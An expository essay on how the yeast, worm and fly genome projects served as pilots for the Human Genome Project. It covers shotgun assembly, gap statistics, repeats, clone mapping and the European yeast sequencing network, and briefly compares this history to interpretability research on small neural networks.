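# Sequencing the yeast, worm and fly genomes before the human genome, and the case for studying small neural networks first

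## How a genome is sequenced, and why anyone would practise on a small one

Between 1989 and 2000 biologists determined the DNA sequences of three small organisms: baker's yeast, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. All three are model organisms, species that biologists had already studied intensively for decades because they are easy to work with and share much of their biology with other organisms. Each project had its own aims, but each also served, some more deliberately than others, as a pilot for the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. A pilot is a smaller project that people carry out partly to learn whether, and how, they can do a larger one. How useful it is depends on whether success on a small system is evidence about a large one.

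The yeast, worm and fly genomes are all much smaller than the human genome. Biologists measure DNA in base pairs, the letters of the sequence; a kilobase (kb) is a thousand of them and a megabase (Mb) a million. Yeast has about 12 Mb. The worm has 100 Mb, or 100,291,840 base pairs in the finished count given by *Genomics in C. elegans*. Berkeley Lab, whose scientists worked on the fly, puts that genome at 180 Mb, of which 120 Mb is euchromatin, the gene-rich part, and 60 Mb is heterochromatin, highly repetitive DNA that laboratories could not copy and therefore could not sequence. The human genome has about 3,000 Mb. The worm therefore has about eight times as much DNA as yeast, the fly less than twice as much as the worm, and humans some 17 times as much as the fly. Even the yeast genome was far longer than the longest continuous human sequence in 1988, which covered 67,000 bases around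 the growth hormone gene, or about one part in 45,000 of the human genome, according to figures in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the joint plan of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy.

### Reads, clones and maps

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of base (A, C, G and T). An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually encodes a protein.

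No laboratory in the 1990s could read a chromosome from end to end. Myers, Sutton and colleagues explain in *A Whole-Genome Assembly of Drosophila* (2000) that the standard chemistry could read at most a thousand or so consecutive bases, and about 500 was usual. Each such stretch is called a read. To get enough DNA to work with, biologists cut the genome into pieces and put each piece into a bacterium or a yeast cell, which copies it whenever the cell divides. The copied piece is called a clone. A cosmid is a clone that holds about 40 kilobases (kb), or 40,000 bases. A bacterial artificial chromosome (BAC) typically holds 150 kb, and a yeast artificial chromosome (YAC) can hold several hundred kb.

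Clones come out of this process in no order, so researchers make a physical map of them. They cut each clone with enzymes that recognise particular short sequences, measure the fragments, and infer that two clones overlap if many of their fragment lengths match. When a chain of overlapping clones covers a chromosome, they can choose a set that covers it with little overlap and sequence each clone separately, which is called clone-by-clone sequencing.

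Each clone is still far longer than a read, so the sequencers use the shotgun principle. They break many copies of the clone at random places, take reads from the pieces, and have a computer program rebuild the original from the overlaps. Tesler (2019), in *Shotgun Sequencing*, shows the idea with a twelve-letter genome, ACAGAGTCCAGT. The reads ACAG, AGTC and CAGT cover every letter, but they sit end to end in the genome, so they have no true overlaps from which to work out their order. Adding the reads AGAG and TCCA gives a two-letter overlap at every join, and all five merge into one unbroken stretch, or contig. A program could still join the reads wrongly, because CAG occurs twice in the genome and CAGT therefore overlaps the end of ACAG by three letters, more than any correct overlap. Real assembly programs guard against chance matches by requiring much longer overlaps (at least 40 bases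 in the fly project), but long sequences that occur more than once in a genome can still mislead them.

The random phase is followed by finishing, in which people close the remaining gaps and resolve doubtful passages one at a time. Berks (1995), in *The C. elegans Genome Sequencing Project*, describes how the worm group did this using extra-long reads, reads from the opposite end of a piece they already had, and a different chemistry where the first gave ambiguous results. The group estimated that the finished sequence was 99.99% accurate. Finishing took skilled labour and accounted for much of the cost of a genome. How much finishing a project needs depends first on how many gaps the random phase leaves.

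### How much random reading is enough

Eric Lander and Michael Waterman published the standard estimate in 1988. Suppose that *N* reads of length *L* fall at random on a target of length *G*. The coverage, meaning the average number of times that the reads include each base, is

*c* = *NL*/*G*

A base stays unread only if no read starts at any of the *L* positions from which a read would cover it. A single read misses all those positions with probability 1 − *L*/*G*. All *N* reads miss them with probability (1 − *L*/*G*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*c*) when the target is much longer than a read. So the unread fraction of the target is about e^(−*c*).

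Counting gaps takes one more step. A gap follows a read if no other read starts before that one ends, and the probability of this is again about e^(−*c*), so *N* reads leave about *N*·e^(−*c*) gaps. Programs also need some minimum overlap before they will join two reads. If that minimum is a fraction *t* of a read, the next read has to start correspondingly earlier, and the expected number of gaps rises to

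*N*·e^(−*c*(1−*t*))

Wendl and Waterston (2002), in *Generalized Gap Model for Bacterial Artificial Chromosome Clone Fingerprint Mapping*, consider a target of 40,000 bases, equivalent to a single cosmid, with reads of 500 bases and a required overlap of 20. Eightfold coverage of this target takes 640 reads and leaves a fraction e^(−8) of the bases unread, which is about 0.00034, or 13 bases. The required overlap is 4% of a read, which makes the exponent −7.68 when calculating gaps, so the expected number of gaps is 640 × 0.00046, or about 0.3. About three in four cosmids should therefore have no gaps after the random phase. At fivefold coverage, which Berks gives for the worm's cosmids, the formula predicts just over three gaps per cosmid.

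If read length, overlap and coverage stay fixed, the number of gaps grows in proportion to the target's length. The table applies the cosmid's figures to whole genomes, so its numbers are the formula's predictions rather than any project's results.

| Target | Size | Reads for eightfold coverage | Expected gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cosmid | 40 kb | 640 | 0.3 |
| Yeast | 12 Mb | 192,000 | 90 |
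| Worm | 100 Mb | 1.6 million | 740 |
| Fly, euchromatin only | 120 Mb | 1.9 million | 890 |
| Human | 3,000 Mb | 48 million | 22,000 |

The formula assumes that the pieces fall at random. If they did, a small genome would be an excellent guide to a large one, and arguably nobody would need the pilot. The formula's approximations are harmless. Wendl and Waterston compared it with an exact calculation and found that it overstated the number of gaps by about 2% at worst. But *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans* (C. elegans Sequencing Consortium, 1998) reports that the worm's map still had gaps when its cosmids covered the genome six times over. According to the formula, sixfold coverage should have left about 0.25% of the DNA outside any cosmid, but about 20% of the worm genome was available only in YACs, because bacteria would not carry it. Some shorter sequences failed in the same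 way inside cosmids that had otherwise cloned well. More random reads do not help with DNA that never enters the library.

The shortfall appears across sequencing projects. *Gap statistics for whole genome shotgun DNA sequencing projects* compared 20 real projects and found that gaps decline with coverage at only about a third of the exponential rate that theory predicts. Finding out how far practice departs from the formula requires sequencing actual DNA, which is one good reason to start with a cheap genome.

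### Why repeats are a different problem

A repeat is a sequence that occurs in several identical or near-identical copies. If the copies are longer than a read, the reads can fit two different genomes equally well. In the two toy genomes below, capitals mark a five-letter repeat, lowercase letters mark the sequence between its copies, and spaces are added for readability.

```
Genome 1:   tt CATCG aa CATCG gg CATCG ac
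Genome 2:   tt CATCG gg CATCG aa CATCG ac
```

If every read is four letters long, genome 1 and genome 2 each have 20 places where a read can start, and both give the same 20 reads: TTCA once, CATC three times, TCGG once, and so on down to CGAC. A program given these reads cannot tell which order of *aa* and *gg* is correct. Taking a thousand times as many reads would only repeat the same 20. A read of seven letters would settle the order, because it is long enough to cross a whole copy of the repeat and include a letter on each side. For instance, ACATCGG occurs in genome 1 but not in genome 2.

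Bresler, Bresler and Tse (2013) prove the general version in *Optimal Assembly for High Throughput Shotgun Sequencing*. An assembly is ambiguous in this way if the genome contains three copies of a repeat, or two different repeats whose copies alternate along the DNA, and no read completely spans any of those copies. The longest such pattern in the genome sets a critical read length, and shorter reads cannot reliably reconstruct the genome at any coverage. In human chromosome 19, they found that the longest alternating pair is 2,248 bases long, more than four times the length of a 1990s read.

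With only two copies, this kind of swap can't happen, but the program may instead merge the reads from both into one copy and leave the sequence between them as a separate contig. Phillippy, Schatz and Pop (2008), in *Genome assembly forensics*, point out that this error is visible in the coverage, which is about sixteenfold in a region where it should be eightfold. A swapped order is harder to detect, and in unlucky cases a wrong assembly passes every check that the data allow.

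Sequencers had two main defences against repeats. One was to use the physical map to assemble a single 40 kb cosmid at a time, so that only repeats with several copies inside that cosmid could mislead them. The other was to read both ends of a piece of DNA of known length, since such a pair of reads can straddle a repeat that neither read crosses. In the toy example, a pair that places *tt* and *aa* five letters apart fits genome 1 and rules out genome 2, where the distance is twelve. Pairs like this also link contigs across gaps to form a scaffold, a series of contigs in known order with gaps of estimated size.

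Myers and colleagues recall that most sequencers long regarded a cosmid as about the largest target worth attempting by shotgun, because gaps and scattered repeats both multiply as the target grows. Whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which breaks up the entire genome at once without a map, went against that view, and the fly genome became its test.

Researchers can therefore calculate the expected number of random gaps in advance from a genome's size, but not the number, length or similarity of its repeats. A program that assembles the fly genome correctly has handled the fly's repeats. How much confidence that justifies about human DNA depends on how similar the two sets of repeats are, which nobody could know in detail until the human genome had been sequenced.

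### What a pilot can be good for

A pilot project can test a method, reveal facts that matter for the larger case, and persuade funders and colleagues. It can do well at one of these and poorly at another, and people who call a pilot a success often have only one in mind.

Sequencing the worm genome began as a test of method. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's newsletter on the genome programme described a trial in which two groups, one American and one British, would sequence 3 Mb of the worm's 100 Mb in three years. They succeeded, and full funding followed in 1993. *From beer to breadboards* (Gaikani, Stolar and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the yeast and worm genomes as pilot tests of the human project's laboratory and computing logistics. The results of such a test apply to a larger project to the extent that it uses the same method and meets the same obstacles. The worm groups'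 success with mapped clones was good evidence that human DNA could be sequenced the same way, but almost no evidence about whether anyone could skip the map.

Facts about a small genome can be useful even if the larger project uses entirely different machinery. This was the main argument of the National Academy of Sciences' *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), the report that shaped the American programme. It recommended work on a bacterium, yeast, the worm, the fly, the mouse and possibly a plant alongside the human genome, while acknowledging that this would roughly double the amount of DNA to sequence. Nearly all of the increase came from the mouse; yeast, worm and fly together add only about a tenth. In return, biologists could find the counterpart of a human gene in an organism they could freely experiment on. In the report's example, a cancer researcher with a newly discovered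 human gene could search for related proteins in simpler species and find out from a fly, a worm or a yeast cell what the gene does. The argument relies on common descent, and the yeast sequence later supported it to a fair degree. Gaikani and colleagues estimate that between a third and a half of yeast genes have human relatives.

Persuasion mattered because there was no settled commitment to sequence the human genome. The 1988 advisers had budgeted about $200 million a year for some fifteen years for the whole programme, but had left the human sequence to a later phase, to begin only if the cost became reasonable. yourgenome's *The pilot project for the Human Genome Project* says that the worm project convinced many people who had doubted that the larger project was feasible, although the worm project's leaders had originally wanted only to understand the worm. When the worm sequence appeared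 in 1998, Francis Collins, director of the National Human Genome Research Institute, said that the work had made the institute confident it could finish the human sequence ahead of schedule. Both statements come from organisations close to the worm project, and Collins's institute had paid for the American half of it. They are decent evidence that the worm project changed minds. But a demonstration can persuade people without being much of a test, so whether it should have changed them depends on the method and the facts.

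The same question has since arisen in computer science. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. As the network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Engineers can inspect every parameter and activation and still not know what algorithm the network is carrying out, much as biologists can have a complete genome sequence and not know what most of its genes do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the parameters and activations. Many researchers in the field have started with networks small enough to examine in full. They have looked for circuits, which are connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation, and have then tried to apply the same methods to the largest models. They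 cannot rely on common descent, as the biologists did, because a small network and a large one share at most a similar design and similar training. They have had to find out by experiment how much of what is true of the small network is also true of the large one.

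## 1981 to 1990: maps of three small genomes and the case for including them

In the 1980s three groups of biologists made physical maps of the small genomes of the worm, yeast and *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium. The worm map was the largest. It began as a tool for studying how an animal develops, and it did much to bring the worm into the human genome project.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, proposed in 1963 to study development in an animal simple enough to handle like a microbe. The historian Soraya de Chadarevian recounts in *Of Worms and Programmes* (1998) that Brenner settled on the worm *C. elegans* after trying about sixty nematode species, and that many colleagues thought the project mad. James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, would not have given Brenner "a penny" for it. By 1986 Brenner's colleagues had traced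 the cell divisions that turn the egg into an adult of 959 cells, and the roughly 8,000 connections among its 302 nerve cells. John Sulston, who had followed the embryo's divisions through a microscope, began mapping the worm's DNA in the early 1980s. Alan Coulson, who had helped Frederick Sanger develop the standard sequencing chemistry, joined him.

In *Genome linking with yeast artificial chromosomes*, Coulson, Waterston and colleagues (1988) gave a practical reason for mapping the worm genome. Breeding experiments with mutant worms could place a gene fairly accurately on a chromosome, but geneticists still had to find its DNA. With a map of ordered clones, they could request the clone that covered the gene's location.

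### Fingerprinting the worm's clones

The mappers had to find out which cosmids overlapped without sequencing them. They cut the DNA of each cosmid with restriction enzymes, which always break the same stretch of DNA into fragments of the same lengths. They separated the fragments by length in a gel and recorded them on film as a column of bands, called the cosmid's fingerprint. The invented example below gives fragment lengths in bases and lines up the fragments that the cosmids share.

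```
Clone P:   310  450  720  980  1340
Clone Q:             720  980  1340  560  1810
Clone R:                             560  1810  260  890
```

A film sorts fragments by size, so it does not show where in the clone each one lies. But P shares three fragment lengths with Q, Q shares two with R, and P shares none with R. The simplest explanation is that the clones overlap in the order P, Q, R.

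Unrelated clones also share some lengths by accident. If every clone gives 20 bands and the film can distinguish 200 positions, two unrelated clones will have about two bands in common. The worm group eventually had 17,500 cosmids, which make 153 million possible pairs, so even a one-in-a-million coincidence would occur about 150 times. The mappers could therefore trust only substantial overlaps, and they missed some real ones that were too short to distinguish from chance matches.

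The historian Miguel García-Sancho (2012), in *From the Genetic to the Computer Program*, describes how Rodger Staden took programs he had written for joining sequence reads and adapted them to join clones. One program listed likely matches and another estimated how far two clones overlapped, but a person looking at the bands on a screen decided whether to accept the join. The group thought this approach was more powerful than full automation.

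The first results appeared in *Toward a physical map of the genome of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986), by Coulson, Sulston, Brenner and Jonathan Karn. They had 860 clusters of clones, or contigs, which were between 35 and 350 kb long and covered about 60% of the genome. By 1987 the group had about 700 contigs and estimated that they covered 90 to 95% of the genome, but progress had stopped.

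Chance alone could explain several hundred gaps. At sixfold coverage, the gap formula *N*·e^(−*c*(1−*t*)) predicts about 190 if two cosmids must share a quarter of their length for the overlap to be recognised, and about 870 if they must share half. But when the mappers searched their cosmids for DNA from the edges of the gaps, they usually found no clone that bridged them. Coulson and colleagues concluded that the bridging clones were extremely rare or did not exist. Their estimate of 90 to 95% was probably also too high. They assumed the genome was 80 Mb long, and 90 to 95% of that is 72 to 76 Mb, or about three quarters of the true 100 Mb. This would fit the later finding that a fifth of the genome was available only in YACs.

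The group had planned to bridge the gaps with very large fragments cut directly from worm DNA by an enzyme whose eight-letter target occurs rarely. YACs, then a new invention, offered an easier way to get large fragments. A YAC surrounds 50 to 1,000 kb of foreign DNA with the parts a yeast cell needs to copy it like one of its own chromosomes. To find a bridge, the mappers used DNA from the last clone in a contig as a probe, since a single strand of DNA sticks to its matching sequence. The probe picked out any YAC that contained the same stretch. They then tested that YAC against an array of the mapped cosmids. If it stuck to cosmids from two contigs, those contigs were neighbours. By 1989 the YACs had closed most of the gaps, but two gaps inside chromosomes were still open when the worm sequence appeared in 1998.

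### Yeast and *E. coli*

Maynard Olson's group mapped yeast by a related method, described in *Random-clone strategy for genomic restriction mapping in yeast* (1986). They cut 5,000 lambda clones, each a bacterial virus carrying about 15 kb of yeast DNA, and stored a list of fragment lengths for each clone. A program grouped the clones that shared enough fragments, then searched for arrangements of the fragments that fit every list in the group. In the example above, fragments 720, 980 and 1340 must lie together in the middle of the map, but they could be in any order. Another clone that contained only two of them would narrow down the order. The method produces a restriction map, which shows where the enzyme cuts as well as which clones overlap.

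The 5,000 clones together were about six times as long as the yeast genome, but in 1986 they gave maps of separate regions rather than whole chromosomes. Of the three maps, only the bacterium's was complete. Kohara, Akiyama and Isono (1987), in *The physical map of the whole E. coli chromosome*, used 3,400 clones to cover all 4,700 kb. They let an enzyme cut each copy of a clone at only some of its sites, then detected only the pieces that included one end of the clone. The lengths of those pieces are the distances from that end to successive cutting sites, so they directly show the order of the sites. Repeating this with eight enzymes gave far more information about each clone than a single fingerprint, and the genome was only about a twentieth as long as the worm's. Kohara then worked with Coulson's group on the YACs.

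By 1989 Watson was in charge of the NIH's genome centre and had to decide which species the human project should pay for. Sulston, Coulson and Waterston recall in *Genomics in C. elegans* that the nearly complete worm map helped convince him to include the worm in this set, nicknamed the project's "Security Council". Watson offered to pay part of the cost of sequencing the worm's first 3 Mb. The three are hardly neutral witnesses, but García-Sancho also dates this offer to 1989. In April 1990 the NIH and Department of Energy described the *E. coli* map as complete and those of yeast and the worm as "extensive".

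### Why a human project should pay for worms and yeast

Cost was the simplest argument for including small genomes. In 1990 a finished base cost $2 to $5, according to the two agencies, so the human genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, or two to five times the budget for the fifteen-year programme. In the best laboratories, one person with one machine could finish about 2,000 bases a day. At 250 working days a year, that person would have needed 6,000 years for the human genome, 200 for the worm and six for a 3 Mb trial. The agencies ruled out any project as large as a human chromosome until the price fell to 50 cents a base. In the meantime, sequencers could practise on small genomes.

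The agencies also argued that nobody could interpret human DNA without experiments on other species. Research on programmed cell death, in which cells an animal no longer needs destroy themselves, later supported this. *From nematode to Nobel* (Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues, 2025) describes how worm biologists searched for mutants in which cells that should have died survived, or the reverse. One gene they found, *ced-9*, protects cells from death. Its human counterpart, *BCL2*, can cause a lymphoma when it is too active, and drugs that block the BCL2 family of proteins now treat some blood cancers. The example supports the choice of species more than the decision to sequence them, because biologists learned what the genes did by studying mutants.

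Small genomes could also produce useful results early. From 1985 worm laboratories sent DNA fragments to Cambridge, where Sulston and Coulson fingerprinted them and returned a printout showing where each one belonged on the map. The early requests that García-Sancho examined concerned genes involved in development and behaviour, the subjects Brenner had started with. From November 1988 researchers could consult the database by modem or over the internet. The partial worm map was already helping people find genes, whereas the human programme had postponed most of its sequencing.

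Including other species also had a political advantage, although the official plan did not mention it. Many biologists feared that a large genome programme would take money from ordinary research grants, and including their species gave some of them a share in the programme. *NCHGR Conducts Model Organism Studies* (1991), an article in the programme's newsletter, Human Genome News, lists NIH-funded work on the worm, yeast, *E. coli*, the mouse and the very small bacterium *Mycoplasma capricolum*, but none yet on the fly. The connection to the programme secured the future of the worm group's research but took away some of its freedom. Sulston wrote in his memoirs that he heard "the prison door shut" when he accepted the sequencing project.

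### The targets in the first American plan

The agencies' plan covered the financial years 1991 to 1995. Members of the congressional appropriations committees received it in February 1990, as *Human Genome News* reported in *Five-Year Plan Goes to Capitol Hill* (1990). The plan named five model organisms: *E. coli*, yeast, the fly, the worm and the mouse. The agencies chose them because biologists already knew a great deal about their genetics. The stated reasons did not include how closely their repeats resembled human ones, which would matter greatly for a test of assembly methods. The mouse genome was no simpler than the human one, and the agencies included it for comparison.

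The sequencing goal was "an aggregate of about 20 million base pairs" spread over several species, "focusing on stretches that are 1 million base pairs long". The goal for human DNA was 10 million base pairs. The agencies also wanted "a genetic map of the mouse genome based on DNA markers" (a map based on how often parents pass on two markers together) and a start on physical maps of one or two mouse chromosomes.

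The totals were modest, since twenty megabases would cover the yeast genome with some to spare, or a fifth of the worm's. The plan set no quota for either organism. The lengths were more demanding, because a continuous megabase would be about six times as long as the longest published genome, that of the Epstein–Barr virus, at 170,000 base pairs. The agencies insisted on long stretches because a laboratory could reach a high total by sequencing many easy fragments without learning how to complete a large region.

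### Objections

The worry about money had some basis. Anderson reported in *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* that the Bush administration had requested $128 million for the genome effort, up from $53 million, and that Congress seemed willing to agree. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the project's leaders, answer in *The Human Genome Project* (2003) that its projected cost of $3 billion was small compared with $11 billion for a particle accelerator or $30 billion for a space station, and that a genome sequence never wears out. That is a fair defence of the total, but it would hardly have reassured a biologist who was competing with other biologists for money.

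Critics also predicted that such repetitive work would put off the best scientists. Collins and colleagues reply that the scale of the project created technical problems that attracted them. But their account of the Sanger Centre, the sequencing institute that Sulston went on to direct, suggests that the critics were partly right. Sulston recalled that at first "everyone did everything". The centre then found it more efficient and accurate to recruit people with different skills and divide the work among them, so that good scientists were not doing all the routine work themselves.

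A deeper objection was that sequencing collected data without a biological question. Most biologists expected research to start from a hypothesis, and some of the project's advocates answered them with large promises. Robert Sinsheimer (1991), in *The Human Genome Initiative*, wrote that the project would help relieve inherited disease and eventually settle old arguments about human nature. The worm map was a better answer, since the laboratories that used it were looking for specific genes. But García-Sancho argues that the move to sequencing weakened the connection between the data and biologists' questions, because the sequencers worked towards their funders' targets and left the use of the data for later, instead of responding to researchers' requests as the mappers had.

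### When the worm became a pilot

Popular histories often present the worm work as a rehearsal for the human genome, which is accurate for the sequencing but misleading for the maps. For instance, yourgenome's *Giants in genomics* tells the story of Waterston's grant under the heading "The pilot study for the Human Genome Project".

When Coulson and his co-authors published the first worm map in 1986, they gave two purposes for their method, helping laboratories compare their clones and building a map of the worm, neither of which had to do with human DNA. Waterston joined the work partly by accident, because the only free space during his sabbatical in Cambridge was in the room where Sulston and Coulson were mapping. In a 1986 proposal for mapping human DNA, which García-Sancho quotes, Brenner did call the experience with the worm "a useful benchmark" for judging the size of the task, but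 the worm project was already well under way.

The worm work came to be called a pilot once the human genome project began to pay for it. The 1990 plan, in its chapter on the human genome, uses "pilot projects" for trial sequencing of regions between 200 kb and 1 Mb, and separately describes model organisms as good systems for testing procedures. In January 1991 the newsletter called the 3 Mb worm trial a pilot project, though it was as much a pilot for the other 97 Mb of the worm genome as for the human genome. The following year Sulston's team described its sequencing as "a technological pilot for the human genome". By the middle of the decade Jonathan Hodgkin and his co-authors were also applying the term to the map, calling the worm a "pilot system" for mapping larger genomes.

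De Chadarevian wrote in 1998 that the worm work "now ranks as a pilot", and García-Sancho argues that the yeast and *E. coli* maps were also recast as pilots after the fact. He connects the worm team's change of language to its new source of money. The maps were never designed as pilots, but the description is not false, because Watson's offer belonged to a set of projects meant to test whether sequencing was feasible before anyone attempted the human genome. Not everyone accepted that success with the worm would carry over to the human genome. Reviewers of Waterston's grant advised him not to spend the money on human sequence.

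## 1989 to 1996: yeast, sequenced by a network of laboratories

In 1989 the European Commission began paying existing laboratories to sequence yeast, rather than building a sequencing centre. André Goffeau, who worked both at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium and for the Commission, recruited the laboratories and gave each a small piece of the genome. The Commission wanted scientists in its member states to work together, and it hoped that breweries and young biotechnology companies would profit from the results. Americans called this the "cottage industry" approach, as García-Sancho, Lowe and colleagues recount in *Yeast Sequencing* (2022). The NIH preferred to pay for a few highly productive centres, and it treated yeast mainly as practice for human DNA. Both kinds of laboratory ended up working on the yeast genome, which made it a test of how to organise sequencing.

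### Chromosome III

Goffeau's network began with chromosome III, one of the smallest of yeast's 16 chromosomes, because biologists already had clones and a physical map of it. The organisers divided the chromosome into overlapping pieces of about 10 kb and sent them to 35 laboratories in ten countries (Engel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2013, *The Reference Genome Sequence of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*). Each laboratory could use any method that met the agreed standards, and most worked by hand. Stephen Oliver, then in Manchester, led the chromosome III team. He reports in *From Petri Plates to Petri Nets, a revolution in yeast biology* (2022) that automated machines produced only 7% of the sequence.

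The work was slow and expensive. It occupied 147 researchers during 1990 and 1991, according to *BAP and BRIDGE*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. At that pace, the network would have needed more than seventy years to sequence the whole yeast genome. *A Milestone in Genome Sequencing* (Winnacker, 1992) put the cost at about 10 Deutschmarks a base, or roughly $6, a little above the range that the American agencies had given in 1990.

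*The complete DNA sequence of yeast chromosome III* (1992) reported the first complete sequence of a chromosome from any organism, 315 kb long. To find the genes in it, the team looked for open reading frames (ORFs), which are stretches of DNA that could encode a protein. A cell reads a gene three bases at a time. Of the 64 possible triplets, 61 each specify an amino acid, a building block of the protein, and the other three are stops, which mark the protein's end. If the four bases were equally common and in random order, the chance of 100 triplets in a row without a stop would be (61/64)^100, or less than 1%. A long stretch without a stop is therefore probably a gene, although a few will occur by chance in a long enough sequence.

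The team found 182 open reading frames that could encode proteins longer than 100 amino acids. Geneticists already knew only 37 of them. Another 29 had some similarity to sequences in the databases, and the other 116, nearly two thirds of the total, resembled no known sequence. Oliver recalls that yeast geneticists had been proud of their map, and that some had thought it complete for functions such as DNA repair.

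The team's experiments suggest why geneticists had missed so many genes. The team disrupted 55 of the new ORFs, and only three proved essential to the cell. It tested 42 of the non-essential ones and found no effect from disrupting 28 of them. Geneticists had usually discovered genes by looking for mutants with visible defects, so they could hardly have found these. The breeding map had also been a poor guide to distance along the DNA. Oliver reports that the ratio between map distance and DNA distance varied more than fortyfold along the chromosome.

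Chromosome III was a good sample of the yeast genome. If the other chromosomes had carried ORFs at the same density, the genome would have had about 7,000. The final count, before the sequencers removed doubtful cases, was 6,275. Less than 3% of the DNA was therefore enough to estimate the total to within about 11%, and it also gave a fair indication of how many genes would be unfamiliar. But extrapolating from one part of a genome to the rest is much safer than extrapolating from yeast to humans.

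The sequence needed more work than the gene count. In *A physical comparison of chromosome III in six strains*, Wicksteed, Collins and colleagues (1994) checked the clones against yeast DNA with restriction enzymes. They found all but four of the 506 six-base cutting sites that the published sequence predicted. This suggested that the clones had changed little while bacteria copied them, but the sites amount to only about 3,000 bases, too few to measure the error rate well. The clones had also come from four related strains of yeast. In the late 1990s two laboratories sequenced the entire chromosome again from a single strain.

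### How the network grew

After the pilot, Goffeau and his colleague Alessio Vassarotti assigned each of the network's chromosomes to a coordinator, who sent cosmids to the participating laboratories. The laboratories earned a fixed price for each finished base. In the later phases this was 2 ECU (the European Community's unit of account before the euro), or about $2.50, according to the CORDIS project record. That was less than half the cost per base of chromosome III, and García-Sancho and colleagues report that the steady decline in price kept the laboratories under pressure to work faster.

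Paying by the base could have encouraged careless work, so the organisers added several checks. The laboratories sent their sequences to the Martinsried Institute for Protein Sequences (MIPS), near Munich. Neighbouring clones overlap, so two laboratories would often have read the same stretch independently, and MIPS could compare their versions. Coordinators usually considered the quality of a laboratory's earlier data when they handed out more cosmids, so careless work could reduce its later income.

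The laboratories also benefited scientifically. Many groups asked for regions containing genes they were already studying, and they typically had about a year to use their data before publication. At the network's regular meetings, experienced sequencers explained their techniques to biologists still learning them.

The nickname "cottage industry" is a little misleading, because some of the most productive members were companies. Genotype, a German firm with six to eight employees, sequenced very large amounts of DNA. Like most of the network, it worked largely by hand. Goffeau calculated that manual sequencing remained faster than automated sequencing until about 1996.

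In 1993 the European, American, British, Canadian and Japanese groups made what Goffeau called a gentlemen's agreement to divide up the remaining work instead of competing. Yeast's DNA comes in 16 chromosomes, most of them under 1.1 Mb, which helped because a group could take on one without waiting for the others. The groups sometimes reassigned pieces to whichever team could do them best. They finished more than 6 Mb, about half the genome, in 1995 alone, and released the last of the sequence on 24 April 1996. When the Commission announced chromosome III, it had expected the whole genome to take until 2000.

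The participants explain this speed differently. *International Team Completes DNA Sequence of Yeast* (NHGRI, 1996) credits the large-scale automation that American and British laboratories brought to the project. NHGRI, the American human genome institute, had paid for the American share, about 21% of the genome. *Life with 6000 Genes* (Goffeau, Barrell and colleagues, 1996), the paper that announced the complete genome, emphasises the excellent clone libraries that existed before most of the sequencing began. Both probably mattered, but of the two, the human project could simply buy only the automation.

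### Network against factory

In total, 92 laboratories took part in the European network and produced 55% of the sequence. Five medium-sized and large centres produced the other 45%. That averages about 70 kb per network laboratory and about 1,100 kb per centre.

Goffeau and colleagues called the centres' approach the "factory". Specialists, some of whom may never have worked with yeast before, automated the sequencing as much as possible, posted their results on the web daily and corrected them as they went along. The network's scientists and students usually studied yeast for its own sake, and they released data only when they believed it was final.

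A large centre and the European network both sequenced the same 170 kb of chromosome XII so that their accuracy could be compared. Each made only two or three errors, or one to two per 100 kb. With so few errors, the test could easily have missed a twofold difference in accuracy, but it showed that small laboratories could do very accurate work, which had surprised some people.

The whole published sequence was probably less accurate. Goffeau and colleagues estimated that it still contained three errors per 10 kb, or about 3,600 in all. That rate is 15 to 30 times the rate in the comparison. They did not explain the difference, but one likely reason is that the comparison involved two capable groups, while the full sequence included several years of work by laboratories of varying experience.

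An average yeast gene has about 1,400 bases of coding sequence, so at three errors per 10 kb, about a third of genes would contain at least one error. At the rate in the comparison, only about 2% would. A single missing or extra base can be serious because it changes how the cell would read every later triplet in the gene.

Later corrections suggest that the estimate of 3,600 was too high. Engel and colleagues resequenced yeast with newer machines, leaving out repeats and other difficult regions that make up about a tenth of the genome. The corrected version, released in 2011, changed 194 proteins, about 3% of the total. The database's curators had already fixed some mistakes by then. *The Saccharomyces Genome Database* (Cherry, Sherlock and Engel, 2026) reports that the curators have examined 161 proposed corrections since 2000 and confirmed 94. These figures are far below 3,600, though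 they do not count every wrong base and omit the corrections made in the late 1990s.

The 2011 update also allows a broader, though less controlled, comparison between the network and the centres. Engel and colleagues found no relationship between the number of changes in a chromosome and the technology used to sequence it. But their counts do differ by who was in charge:

| Chromosomes | Led by | Altered genes and intergenic stretches per 100 kb |
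|---|---|---|
| V, VIII, IX, XIII | Stanford, Washington University or the Sanger Centre | 2.0 |
| VII, X, XI, XIV, XV | European network | 4.3 |
| II | European network | 10.0 |

The network appears to have done worse, but a strain difference could account for most of the changes in its five chromosomes in the middle row. Those chromosomes came mainly from a different strain than the one Engel and colleagues resequenced, and the two strains differ at about four bases per 100 kb. This does not explain chromosome II, which had the most changes even though curators had already revised it 13 times. The network's quality was therefore generally good but perhaps less consistent than the centres'.

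The network and the centres also depended on each other. Some of the network's laboratories and companies worked on chromosomes XII and XVI alongside the centres. The centres asked individual yeast geneticists for help with repetitive regions. Ed Louis in Oxford, for example, supplied clones from the ends of many chromosomes, where the DNA is particularly repetitive.

### Why the authors expected the centres to win

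Goffeau and colleagues were proud of the network but doubted that many small laboratories would take part in future genome projects. They expected large centres to do most of the sequencing and to call on small laboratories only for difficult regions that needed specialist knowledge. They did not argue the point at length, but their figures make the reason clear.

The most productive small laboratories, with two or three people, each finished 200 kb a year. The human genome would have taken one such laboratory 15,000 years, or 1,500 of them ten years. The network was also expensive, at about five times the threshold of 50 cents a base that the American agencies had set in 1990. Goffeau and colleagues thought it would soon be routine to meet that threshold by sequencing 10 Mb in a year for less than $5 million.

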